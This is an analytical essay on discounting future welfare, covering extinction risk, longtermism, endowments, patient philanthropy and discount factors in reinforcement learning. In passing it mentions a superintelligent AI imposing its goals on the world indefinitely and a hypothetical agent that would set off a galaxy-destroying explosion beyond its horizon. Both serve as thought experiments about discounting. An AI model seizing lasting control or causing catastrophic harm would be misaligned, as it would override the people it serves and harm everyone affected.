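Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives us more to prevent but leaves less of a future to save, and these two effects cancel out. If we instead remove one percentage point of risk, a higher starting risk makes the benefit smaller. The reduction is worth half a century when the risk starts at 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it starts at 20%.

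Thorstad then considers two changes to the model that make reducing risk more valuable. In the first, the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth nearly 50,000 times the value of our own century if the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times if it is 20%. In the second, value doesn't grow, but every century's risk is reduced by a tenth. If the risk started at 20%, this would be worth five-ninths of the value of our own century.

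A pessimist can avoid this conclusion if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have powerful technology but haven't yet learned to control it. The table shows how many centuries of human life a one-tenth reduction in this century's risk is worth if the risk stays at 20% for a while and then falls.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
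|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the period of danger has to be short, and nearly complete safety has to follow it. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of this year. The first person should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

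He doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century, and engineered diseases could travel between planets. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it.

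*Extinction risk and longtermism* answers that some dangers are not repeated every century. Nuclear war can break out in any year while the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be more like a one-time risk. If people survive its arrival, or if nobody can build it, much of that danger may be over. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other dangers permanently. Thorstad sets this possibility aside, saying it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper.

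The reply holds even if the danger is unlikely to end. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% per century after two centuries and a 95% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8 centuries of human life, 80 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. If the risk might instead fall to one in a million per century, the same reduction is worth about 800 centuries. As in Weitzman's table, the safest scenario accounts for most of the average even though it is unlikely.

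Thorstad is therefore right about what follows from a high and permanent risk, but someone who accepts his models needs to be very confident that the risk is permanent before treating the far future as unimportant. His critic's case also has a weakness, because it depends on a subjective estimate. The critic puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, and when a reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, replied that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5%, the 8 centuries in the example shrink to about 0.9 of a century.

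Thorstad also suggests that opponents of longtermism could use extinction risk in place of pure time preference. A risk of 20% a century is equivalent to a discount of about 0.22% a year, which leaves 80% of the weight after one century, about 11% after ten, and almost none after a hundred. This would reduce the importance of the very distant future without assuming that later people matter less. It would have little effect on decisions about people born in the next few decades.

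### Only what the event would destroy

In the formula at the start of this section, the agent gets nothing once the stream has ended. Often she would still get something. Let S(t) be the chance that the event hasn't happened by year t, u(t) the utility of that year if it hasn't, and w(t) the utility if it has. Expected utility in year t is then

S(t)u(t) + (1 − S(t))w(t) = w(t) + S(t)(u(t) − w(t))

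The risk of an event justifies discounting a future benefit only to the extent that the event would reduce that benefit. A father who may die before his daughter grows up has a reason to discount the pleasure of seeing her graduate, but not the good her education will do her, because she can benefit from it without him. If he buys life insurance, the money will reach her only if he has died. With a 1% risk of death each year, the chance that he will have died is 1% after one year and 39% after fifty, so the weight on this benefit grows with time.

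The same restriction applies to humanity. The critical post points out that a nuclear war might kill most people but not everyone, and that the survivors and their descendants could live for a very long time in the climate we leave them. A disease that killed every human would probably spare other species, and some of our policies will affect animals for thousands of years. Stern's 0.1% is a rate for human extinction, so it gives us no reason to discount what happens to those animals.

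The size of the discount also depends on evidence about the event. Humanity's long survival is harder to use as evidence than the survival of a deal, because nobody would be here to observe it if humanity had died out. But people who disagree about the hazard can still investigate asteroids, weapons and diseases, and may change their minds when they learn more.

People who discount for extinction risk can't choose a hazard just because it produces a convenient discount rate. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, one of the gloomiest well-known estimates. Even if we treat a collapse as the end of everything valuable and spread the risk evenly over the years, his estimate implies a discount of only about 0.7% a year. To discount at 5% a year because of extinction alone, someone would have to believe that humanity has about one chance in 170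 of surviving the next century.

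## Discounting for limited foresight and control

Even if humanity survives for thousands of years, we may be unable to help the people alive then. In the online discussion where one participant proposed a discount of 30% a generation, another replied that discounting is "a reflection of your ignorance and impotence" about the distant future. In his view, there is little point in thinking about people who will live then, because we don't know what would help them and couldn't do much about it anyway, but we don't care about them any less.

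Someone who wants to help people in the year 3000 faces several obstacles. She can't tell what her actions will have led to by then. Even when she can foresee something, she may be unable to change it. *Can we predictably improve the far future?* (Tarsney 2019) gives the example of the local supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. We can be confident that it will still contain over a million galaxies in a million years, partly because nobody can alter it. Working out remote consequences also takes time she could spend on something else. And people alive in 2990 will know much more about what is needed in 3000, so she may do better to leave the job to them.

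### The difference an act makes

Suppose a woman can pay for a well in a village without clean water. Each year the village has clean water, there is a 4% chance that it will lose its supply by the next year. Each year it has none, there is a 6% chance that somebody else will provide it. A year of clean water is worth 100 units of utility to the village, whichever year it is.

| Years ahead | Chance of clean water if she pays | Chance if she doesn't | Expected difference in that year |
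|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 units |
| 1 | 96% | 6% | 90 units |
| 10 | 74% | 39% | 35 units |
| 25 | 63% | 56% | 7 units |
| 50 | 60.2% | 59.7% | 0.5 units |

Her effect has a 90% chance of persisting from each year to the next, so the expected difference after t years is 100 × 0.9^t. She would get the same figures if she discounted the villagers' welfare by 10% a year. But a year of clean water will still be worth 100 units to them in fifty years. By then they have about a 60% chance of having it whether she pays or not, so her payment makes almost no difference to whether they have it.

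Part of this decline is good news, because it comes from the chance that others would have helped anyway. If a scientist discovers a vaccine five years before anyone else would have, the discovery makes a large difference for those five years and perhaps none afterwards, even if doctors use the vaccine for centuries.

How quickly our influence fades also depends on the act. Tarsney suggests that if he carved his initials deeply into a remote rock, they might last a thousand years or more, partly because nobody would care enough to remove them. He suspects a general trade-off. A problem is a good one to work on if it matters and people can change it, but then other people are likely to change it too, in ways that are hard to foresee. So no single curve D(t) describes how our influence fades. Someone with a pure time preference, by contrast, gives a unit of utility in 2100 the same reduced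 weight whatever produces it.

### Effects that nobody can predict

One participant in the same discussion thought that discounting happens automatically. He argued that nobody can predict how an act today will affect the year 3000, so its expected effect on that year is about zero.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify discounting future utility. Suppose a new research institute has an equal chance of producing either nothing or 200 units of utility a century from now. The expected benefit is 100 units, so an agent who maximises expected utility will value the institute as highly as a guaranteed 100 units.

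The expected effect shrinks if we also become unsure whether the act will do good or harm. If the act has a chance p of adding 100 units and otherwise takes 100 away, its expected effect is 100 × (2p − 1), which is 80 units when p is 90%, 10 units when p is 55% and nothing when p is 50%. If p moves towards 50% as we look further ahead, the result resembles a discount, but it comes from our uncertainty rather than the date. A doctor who can't tell whether a drug will cure her patient tonight or poison him has just as little reason to give it to him.

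Björn Lundgren and Karolina Kudlek think we know too little about the far future to identify the best actions for it. Tristan D (2024) summarises their argument in *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* Antibiotics once seemed the greatest medical discovery, and nobody can estimate what medical research will have done for people in 10,000 years. Technology also changes what people value, as contraceptives did during the sexual revolution, so we may not know what later generations will want.

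The historical record gives them some support. Tarsney says it is very hard to find accurate and interesting predictions of events more than a century ahead. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts on world politics often did little better than chance. Someone trying to shape the distant future in 1800 would not have known about evolution or computers, and we may be missing equally important ideas. But Tarsney knew of no studies measuring how accuracy falls as forecasts get longer. Without such studies, we can't say whether our foresight declines exponentially, hyperbolically or in some other way.

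Toby Ord replied to Lundgren and Kudlek that we can give later people things that are useful whatever they value, such as a civilisation that hasn't collapsed and resources they can trade for what they need. He compared this to helping people in distant countries. Another commenter objected that we can visit distant countries, but we have never seen the far future and can't contact it. That is a good objection to the comparison, but Ord's proposal requires much less knowledge than choosing a policy for the year 12,000.

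### The short-sighted chess program

The commenter who blamed ignorance and impotence used chess programs to show how limited computing power can have the same effect. A weak program looks only a few moves ahead. It falls for sacrifices, in which the opponent gives up a piece to gain something bigger later, and misses good sacrifices of its own. It often plays as if it cared more about the next few moves than about the outcome of the game.

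Suppose a chess program searches eight half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). It can win a pawn, worth 1 point, on the first half-move, but it will then lose a rook, worth 5 points, on the tenth. It takes the pawn because its search stops before the rook is lost. A second program searches far enough to find the loss but discounts points by 20% per half-move. The loss comes nine half-moves after the gain, so it counts for only 5 × 0.8^9, or about 0.67 points, and this program takes the pawn too.

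If both programs have enough computing power to look ten half-moves ahead, the first no longer makes its mistake and leaves the pawn alone. The second still takes the pawn, because its choice was never due to missing information.

Another participant in the discussion said that chess was a bad example of discounting, since a win counts the same whether it takes five moves or fifty. He also said that an agent with little computing power doesn't have to ignore remote events, because it can estimate them with a less accurate method that needs less computation. Chess programs do something like this. When a program stops searching, it scores the position it has reached, partly by counting the pieces. A player with more pieces usually goes on to win, so the score is a crude estimate of the rest of the game, even if the program searches only a few moves ahead.

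The first commenter still classified the program's neglect of unseen moves as temporal discounting, pointing out that chess programs prefer checkmate in twenty moves to checkmate in a hundred. But that preference is useful even if every win is equally valuable, because a program without it might keep putting off the winning move. Calling every search limit a discount also hides the difference between an agent that doesn't know about a later disaster and one that knows but doesn't care. Yudkowsky's agent with a thousand-year horizon could know that the galaxy would explode in year 1,001 and set off the explosion anyway.

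An agent who cares equally about all dates may still limit how far ahead she looks. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so checking every line two half-moves deeper takes over a thousand times as much work. But she should make at least a rough estimate of the value of what lies beyond her search, rather than treat it as worthless. Someone who estimated the pleasure in her life by adding up only the next few years would never put up with unpleasant schooling for the sake of a higher income later.

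### Effects that last

The woman's well adds 100 units in its first year, and the effect then fades by 10% a year, so it is worth 1,000 units in total. An effect that starts at only 1 unit a year but fades by 0.02% a year is worth 5,000. Someone neutral about time should therefore look for effects that last, even if they start small.

Whether we can influence the very distant future at all is an important question for longtermists. Greaves and MacAskill admit in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that their initial argument falls short of a proof mainly because it doesn't show that this is possible. They devote a section of the paper to arguing that it is.

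In Tarsney's model, we try to put the world into a good state, which lasts until some outside event ends it, and the chance of such an event is the same every year. When he applies the model to human survival, the outside event is a later extinction that our efforts did nothing to prevent. He finds that reducing the risk of extinction has a higher expected value than a comparable effort to help people in the near future, as long as the chance of such an event is below about 2 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, the benefit of preventing extinction now has about an 82% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 14% chance of lasting 10,000.

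Tarsney thinks that assuming a constant risk is unfavourable to the far future, because he would expect the risk to fall once people settle other star systems. Thorstad's doubts about whether the risk will fall also apply here. Tarsney also warns that the model depends on intuitive judgements about several other numbers and leaves out ideas and events that nobody has thought of yet.

Nobody can make up for extinction afterwards, as they could for the loss of a well. Part of the woman's effect disappeared because someone else might have brought water to the village. If we prevent extinction, our effect fades only through the risk of a later catastrophe. Even the participant who thought our expected effect on the year 1,000,000 is almost always about zero made an exception for preventing near-future extinction.

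Tarsney describes other events that people can influence beforehand but can hardly reverse afterwards. His example is the arrival of a superintelligent AI with the power to impose its goals on the world indefinitely. If this were fifty years away, someone who wanted to affect the world a million years from now would mainly need to foresee the next fifty years. He adds that such a system's goals might still drift, for instance through errors in its code, though it might have ways to correct them.

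A lasting effect can be bad. In the discussion of Lundgren and Kudlek's article, Tristan D pointed out that preventing extinction keeps people alive but doesn't ensure that they are happy, and that it could be among the worst things to work on if the future is full of suffering. A commenter answered that later generations could choose to die out. That option wouldn't help people or animals who had no say, so the case for preventing extinction requires some confidence that the future will be more good than bad.

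Lundgren and Kudlek also argue that we already have enough reason to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive now and the next few generations, so thinking about the far future changes nothing. But considering the far future could still change how much we spend. Laura Duffy's analysis, which covers less than 200 years, found that even under conservative assumptions, work on existential risk was within a factor of ten of a leading malaria charity in cost-effectiveness. With the two so close, a benefit that lasted for thousands of years could determine which should get the money.

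### Hanson's challenge

If we don't know what later people will need, we could leave them money and let them decide how to spend it. Robin Hanson proposed this in a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, and another reader later agreed, since we know so little about the future. That reader said a discount rate should reflect what our efforts can achieve in the future, not how much that future matters.

*A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a forum post from 2013, quotes a challenge that Hanson based on this possibility in 2008. He wrote that distant times are "ridiculously easy to help via investment". At a return of 2% a year, a dollar grows by a factor of about 1.6 × 10^103 in 12,000 years. Even with only a one in a thousand chance that anyone will be there to receive the money, the expected gain is more than a googol dollars. Yet people aren't eager to invest for the year 14,000. Hanson asked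 how they could claim to care about that era "the tiniest bit", and how it could be moral to care about its people almost as much as about people now. He suspected that those who support policies for the far future want to control it and be praised for their foresight.

Hanson compounds the growth in his example for 12,000 years but applies the chance of failure only once. One commenter objected that a war or a revolution could wipe out the fund in any year. He calculated that with a 1% risk each year, the chance that the money lasts 12,000 years is about 4 in 10^53. The table shows how different risks would affect Hanson's dollar.

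| Yearly risk of losing the fund | Chance that it lasts 12,000 years | Expected value of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30% | about $5 × 10^102 |
| 0.5% | about 8 × 10^-27 | about $10^77 |
| 1% | about 4 × 10^-53 | about $7 × 10^50 |
| 1.96% | about 6 × 10^-104 | $1 |
| 4.5% (99% a century) | 10^-240 | about $10^-137 |

The commenter's 1% annual risk isn't enough to defeat Hanson's argument, because with a 2% return the investment's expected value still rises by about 1% a year. It stops rising only when the risk is about as high as the return, so the argument depends heavily on how quickly endowments fail.

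### Endowments that failed

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks they fail very quickly. He cites an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations disappear within a century, or 4.5% a year, the rate in the table. The Islamic world had scores of thousands of waqfs, charitable endowments meant to last forever, and very few survive. He knows of no survivors among the many endowed temples and hospitals of the Greco-Roman world.

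A large endowment can be more likely to be seized. By Gwern's account, the Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the state seized its property, and its wealth made it a target. Endowments can also survive but stop doing what their founders wanted. A loose charter lets later managers take the money for their own causes, while a strict one may hold them to a purpose that has become useless or harmful.

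Individual funds have had mixed results. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years, and the two gifts earned about 2% a year after inflation. The estate of Wellington R. Burt lost about three quarters of its real value over almost a century, even though the American economy grew and the estate suffered no great scandal or confiscation.

The economist Philip Trammell has criticised Gwern's use of this evidence, suggesting that many of the failed charities may not have been meant to be permanent. Gwern replied persuasively that founders of temples and monasteries intended them to last, and that Islamic law didn't allow a temporary waqf.

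Trammell's other criticism, that endowments in the same region tend to fail together, as when a conqueror seizes them all, is stronger. Trammell illustrates it with an assumed 0.5% chance of such a conquest each year, which gives a waqf a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If its founder had divided a billion dollars among a billion waqfs of one dollar each, a single conquest would have destroyed them all, and a historian might conclude that the chance of survival was below one in a billion. Gwern replied that a billion failures would still be a valid observation about how long waqfs last. That is true, but they would be evidence about one conquest, not a billion independent risks. Still, Gwern's examples come from several civilisations, so shared disasters can't account for all of them.

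In another reply to Gwern, Carl Shulman argued that the risk of confiscation has fallen sharply in advanced societies and might become extremely low under a stable world government or an automated legal system. As with Weitzman's discount rates, the safest scenarios then dominate the expected value. If there is one chance in a million that the yearly risk is 0.01%, and it is otherwise 4.5%, a dollar is still worth about 5 × 10^96 dollars in expectation, almost all of it from the safe scenario.

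Gwern answered that it is even easier to describe scenarios in which the risk rises, and that "improbability needs to work both ways". But those scenarios can at worst reduce the payoff to zero, so adding more of them doesn't cancel the enormous payoff in the safe one. His comparison of Shulman's reasoning to Pascal's wager is stronger, since a reasonable person may refuse to choose where all her money goes based on a one-in-a-million scenario.

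### What the money would buy

The payoff can't be as large as the table suggests. At 2% a year, one dollar would grow to roughly 10^80 dollars in about 9,300 years, or one dollar for every atom in the observable universe. The rate of return must fall long before then, however safe the fund is.

Hanson's figure also measures dollars, not utility. One commenter noted that $1,000 is about 0.00000000125% of a world economy of $80 trillion. If the fund only grows as fast as the economy, its share will be the same in the distant future, when everyone may be very rich. By the reasoning behind the Ramsey formula, if the recipients have become richer at the same rate as the fund has grown, the fund will do them only as much good as $1,000 does for an average person today if η is 1, and less if η is 2. The fund could still do enormous good if growth produced more people instead of richer ones, or if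 some people were still poor.

These doubts make it harder to infer people's values from their failure to invest. Most people had also never heard Hanson's argument, as another commenter observed. Even if the investment worked exactly as he described, a pure time preference of 1.93% a year would be enough for someone to turn it down. At that rate, the welfare of people 35 years from now still has about half its full weight, so she could refuse to invest for the year 14,000 and still care a great deal about her grandchildren. Hanson would be right that she gives the year 14,000 almost no weight, but that wouldn't show that she should.

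An altruist who does care about the year 14,000 also has other ways to invest. If she saves ten children from malaria, they may grow up to do useful work, and the wealth they add to the economy can also compound. Gwern suggests scientific research. Shulman points out that she could try to prevent the wars and confiscations that would end the compounding.

### When a patient donor should give

A donor who doesn't discount future welfare may have a reason to delay giving even if she isn't thinking about the next 12,000 years. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) asks how such a donor should divide her money between giving now and investing to give later, especially when other donors to the same cause are less patient. He concludes that, on standard assumptions, she should usually invest most of it.

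When she should give depends partly on what the other donors plan to spend. Suppose they plan to spend $90 million on vaccinations this decade and $10 million in the next, and she has $10 million to add. If she gives it now, she raises this decade's spending by a ninth. If she waits, she doubles the next decade's spending even without interest, and that probably does more good. The others may respond by spending more of their own money now, so her best plan also depends on how they react to it. Trammell finds that she can often do best by investing and giving nothing until she is rich enough to subsidise the others' later spending, and that her relative gain from a good plan grows without limit as her share of the total wealth shrinks.

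A participant in the forum discussion *Concerns with longtermism* found this kind of reasoning absurd because it would lead him never to give anything. If his money earns 2% a year after inflation, he could always do more good by waiting. He concluded that he should discount future good by at least the rate of return and value one life saved today as much as two lives saved in 35 years. The reply was that if someone discovered an investment that returned more than 100% a year, the participant would suddenly have to believe that saving a life next year was less than half as valuable as saving one now.

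The reply is right. A high return is a reason to give later, but it would be strange if it also made a later death less bad. The donor also doesn't need a discount to stop him from waiting forever. If the cost of saving a life rises by 3% a year while his fund earns 2%, he will save more people by giving today, even if he values their lives equally whenever he saves them.

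## Putting the discount in beliefs or in ultimate values

The donor who gives today because lives are getting more expensive to save would wait if saving them started to get cheaper, since he is in a hurry only because of what he believes about costs. If he had instead allowed for rising costs by giving later lives less weight in his ultimate values, he might stay in a hurry long after costs began to fall.

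An agent can allow for risk and ignorance about the future in its beliefs, by working out how likely each benefit is, or in its values, by caring less about everything that comes later. Both methods can lead to the same choices until the risks or the agent's knowledge of them change.

### Paying for a longer life

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each gain 1 unit of utility a year while they live, including this year, and each has a 5% chance of dying every year. A treatment would cut that chance to 1%. How much utility would each of them give up now for it?

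Anna has no pure time preference, so she adds up the utility she expects. With a constant hazard of 5%, the total is 1/0.05, or 20 units. The treatment lowers the hazard to 1%, which raises the total to 1/0.01, or 100 units, so she would give up as many as 80 units of utility for it.

Ben once decided to allow for the risk of death by discounting at 5% a year. The discount has since become part of his ultimate values, and he no longer considers the risk separately. He values his future at 20 units with or without the treatment, so he won't pay anything for the treatment.

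Clara applies Ben's discount and, like Anna, also accounts for the risk. Each year therefore has 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, times the weight of the year before, and her future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10.3 units. The treatment raises the yearly factor to 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.9405, and the total to about 16.8.

| | Value of the future at 5% risk | At 1% risk | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
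| Anna: risk in her beliefs | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben: a 5% discount in place of the risk | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Clara: both | 10.26 | 16.81 | 6.55 |

Before the doctor offered the treatment, Anna and Ben would have made the same choices between early and late benefits. Ben's discount leads him to choose badly only when his choice affects the risk. He would also choose badly if a job offered 1.1 units a year but doubled his risk of death to 10%. He would value that future at 22 units and take the job, while Anna would value it at 11 and refuse.

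If Clara discounts to allow for the risk of death, she has counted the risk twice. But if she would care 5% less about next year even if she were certain to survive, she has counted it once, and the treatment is worth only about six and a half units to her. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can detect double counting only by asking why she discounts.

Mistakes in beliefs are also easier to correct. If Anna overestimates the risk of death, better statistics can change her mind, but they won't change Ben's, because his discount is no longer an estimate of anything. He also has no motive to rewrite his values, because his exponential discount never puts him in conflict with his later self.

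A discount that suits one kind of benefit may also be wrong for another. In the forum debate, one participant imagined that the go player from an earlier section has a small stroke about every six months, which turns 5% of his wins into losses, and an insight about once a year, which turns 10% of his losses into wins. The participant asked whether this uncertainty would justify a discount, but said he hadn't done the calculation.

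The player should expect any advantage he gains from a lesson to shrink by about 19% a year on average, since 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 is about 0.81. But a prize of 50 units that he is certain to receive in five years is still worth 50. If he built the 19% discount into his ultimate values to value lessons correctly, he would value the prize at only about 18.

A commenter in a discussion of human extinction made a similar complaint about discount factors in general, calling them a crude stand-in for the difficulty of prediction, the chance that someone closer to the time will deal with the problem, and economic growth. He argued that none of these is a reason to care less about extinction, because it is easy to predict that extinction will last, nobody would be left to deal with it, and there would be no economy to grow.

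The person he was answering instead had in mind someone who cares only about people close to her in space and time. She might regard the end of humanity as about as bad as 100 deaths in her family, so a 0.01% chance of it would trouble her no more than a 1% chance of one death in her family. We may think she should care more, but the commenter's argument doesn't apply to her, because her preference isn't a stand-in for anything else.

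### Changing the risk to see what happens

One participant in the forum debate proposed distinguishing the two kinds of discounting by changing the risk an agent faces and seeing whether its discounting changes too. If a woman becomes more patient when her life becomes safer, her impatience was a response to danger, but if she stays exactly as impatient, it was part of what she ultimately wants.

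His opponent replied that this tests only whether she is rational, because any rational agent responds to a change in risk, whether or not it also has a pure time preference. Clara's case shows that he was right. Her annual discount falls with the risk, from 9.75% before the treatment to 5.95% after it, but it would be wrong to conclude that all of her discounting derives from the risk.

The first participant also described a better version of the test, which is to calculate how much discounting the known risks would produce by themselves and see what is left over. To do this, we divide each person's yearly factor by the chance of surviving the year. For Anna the result is 1 both before and after the treatment, so she has no pure time preference. For Clara it is 0.95 both times, reflecting her 5% preference. Ben's result is 1 before the treatment, like Anna's, but about 0.96 after it, so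 measuring his discount only once would have missed the problem.

However, a man with no pure time preference who didn't believe that the treatment worked would behave just like Ben. We therefore need to know what people believe about the risk as well as how they choose. Students in the Tokyo study described earlier were asked how likely they thought they were to be paid, which provides some of this information.

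We can also mistake a person's expectations about the benefits for a pure time preference. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, show that a reward that grows more slowly has the same effect on choices as a steeper discount. Suppose Diana has no pure time preference, but her health is declining and she expects to enjoy each year 5% less than the one before. At a 5% risk of death, her future is worth 10.3 units, and the treatment would raise that to 16.8, the same values as for Clara. To tell the two women apart, we would have to offer them something that Diana's poor health won't make less enjoyable.

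For this reason, Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that experimenters vary the risks and the rewards separately. They point out that even someone with a single discount rate should appear to discount food faster than money, because food goes bad. Similarly, a person who can barely afford to eat may seem extremely impatient in a standard experiment only because her needs are urgent.

Pitis (2019) proves a theorem in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that shows a more general obstacle. If an agent satisfies his seven conditions of rationality and always chooses the best plan, then for every discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, some set of rewards would make the same plan best. The reward for each action is the total value of acting that way minus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. So even if we knew everything an agent does, we couldn't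 work out its discount without also knowing something about what it finds rewarding. The test works for Anna, Ben and Clara because we assumed that each year of life brings them 1 unit.

The test also can't show where a discount came from. The opponent in the debate suggested that evolution may have built impatience into people. Even if the dangers our ancestors faced explain that impatience, people could still value getting things sooner for its own sake, just as they can enjoy sugar without thinking about calories. Tannira and Bettencourt explain that, under natural selection, the value of later offspring falls at a rate equal to the death rate plus the rate of population growth. Like Ben, a creature that inherited this rate as a fixed preference would keep its old discount after moving somewhere safer.

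It is hard to say how far people resemble that creature. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than the rates researchers find in humans and animals. Pure time preference might explain some of the gap, but volatile rewards, poverty and missed opportunities could account for much of it.

### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

With artificial agents, we can at least ask the person who chose the discount. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Its designer usually sets a discount factor, γ (gamma), and the program multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. If γ is 0.95, the weights are the same as in Yudkowsky's examples, with steps in place of years.

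The designer may have chosen 0.95 because the task has a 5% chance of ending after each step. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) calculates that this corresponds to a mean lifetime of 19 periods, which makes 20 rewards including the present one. The designer may instead prefer early rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call discounting for either reason "inherent" because it is part of the task description. They call it "artificial" when the designer adds it only as part of the solution method.

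An artificial discount makes the computation easier. A program can start with guesses about how good each situation is and improve them through repeated updates. With γ at 0.95, each full update shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of guesses by at least 5%, so the program approaches the same answer whatever guesses it starts with. A gap of 100 units falls below 1 within 90 updates. With γ at 0.99, that reduction is guaranteed only after 459 updates, and with γ at 1 it is not guaranteed at all.

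*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts economics, where the discount factor represents what a person wants, with reinforcement learning, where designers often treat it as a setting to adjust until the program works well. Textbooks don't always separate these two uses. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) justifies the factor by uncertainty about the future, the apparent impatience of people and animals, the interest early gains can earn, and mathematical convenience. Each of these reasons could support a different number, and a designer who accepts them all still has to decide which apply to the task.

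Uncertainty is the reason for discounting most likely to lead to double counting. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says that programs should often favour immediate rewards because outcomes become less certain with delay. But its example already gives the probability of every outcome. A program in situation A can try to move to situation B, and succeeds 80% of the time. Once there, it can stay and is certain to collect 1 unit at every step. If it keeps trying, its chance of having reached B is 80% after one step, 96% after two and 99.2% after three. The later rewards are therefore more likely than the early ones, and the program already includes these probabilities when it calculates expected reward. Discounting could still allow for dangers that the example leaves out, but the uncertainty in the example is not a reason to discount.

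If the factor does represent the chance that the task will end, designers can estimate it. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process that a controller adjusts once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. This requires a factor of about 0.999998 an hour. A factor of 0.99, a common default, would imply that the process lasts only about four days on average, so a designer can't justify using it here by the risk of breakdown.

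Even an accurate estimate of the risk works only if the program can't affect that risk. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant factor may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the situation or on what the program does. A robot whose constant factor stands for the risk of breakdown is in Ben's position and has no reason to accept maintenance that would make it last longer. The designer can fix this by including breakdowns among the possible outcomes, with their own probabilities.

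Another remedy is to let the discount factor vary. Pitis derives one that depends on the situation and the action, and that can even exceed 1 for a while as long as the agent discounts in the long run. If Ben used a factor of 0.95 without the treatment and 0.99 with it, he would value his future at 20 and 100 units, as Anna does. But he would have to learn the risk to set the factor, so his discount would again depend on his beliefs.

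### When a convenient discount does no harm

Designers have good practical reasons to use a lower discount factor than the task requires. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a lower factor can improve results when a program has little data, because it acts like a penalty that keeps the program from fitting that data too closely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that, in programs that learn to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it runs, higher factors helped with planning further ahead but made learning less stable.

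*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but adds that lowering it generally makes complicated programs perform more steadily, even if their designers don't want any discounting. This seems a good reason to train a program with a discount, as long as nobody judges the result by that discount. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses one factor to guide learning and another to evaluate what the program has learned. A designer who cares equally about all steps could therefore train several programs with a factor of 0.95 and then choose the one that earns the most reward without a discount.

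Sometimes the discount doesn't affect the final plan. If a task has finitely many situations and actions, there is always a critical value of the discount factor γ above which the same plan stays best, however close γ gets to 1. In a navigation task that Dewanto and Gallagher tested, the critical value was about 0.83, so a factor of 0.95 would have given the same best plan as one closer to 1. But the critical value is hard to calculate and differs even between similar tasks, so a designer usually can't know in advance whether a convenient factor is high enough.

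If the discount factor is too low, the program may never do what its designer wanted. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and shows that a program that minimises discounted costs may fail to reach a goal it could reach. Suppose a robot can wait at a cost of 1 unit a step, or travel to its goal in five steps at a cost of 3 units each, after which it has no more costs. Without discounting, going costs 15 units in total, while the cost of waiting grows without limit. With a factor of 0.9, going costs 12.3 units and waiting only 10, so the robot never sets off, though it would with a factor of 0.95.

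A low discount factor can also stop a program from learning. Tannira and Bettencourt describe exploration as an investment that gives up some reward now for more later. Suppose one lever always gives 0.8 units, and another has a 10% chance of always giving 1 unit and otherwise always gives nothing. One pull of the second lever reveals which kind it is. On average, that pull gives 0.7 units less than the first lever would, but it adds 0.02 units to every later pull. With a factor of 0.95, the later gains are worth 0.38 units, so the program never tries the second lever. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth 1.98 units, so it does.

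Whether the program is right not to try depends on what the 0.95 was for. If there really is a 5% chance that someone will remove the levers after each pull, the program is right. But if the designer chose 0.95 for convenience and the levers will be there for another 10,000 pulls, the program gives up an expected gain of about 200 units to save 0.7.

### What designers should leave to the agent

The participant who proposed varying the risk thought that designers should leave discounting out of an AI's values. He argued that they should describe the outcomes they want and let the AI work out what might go wrong and how far ahead it can usefully plan. If the AI later becomes safer or better at prediction, the discounting it derives this way will adjust, whereas a fixed discount would keep handicapping it. Similarly, an AI that needs gold for some purpose will value it as a means, so designers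 don't have to make it value gold for its own sake.

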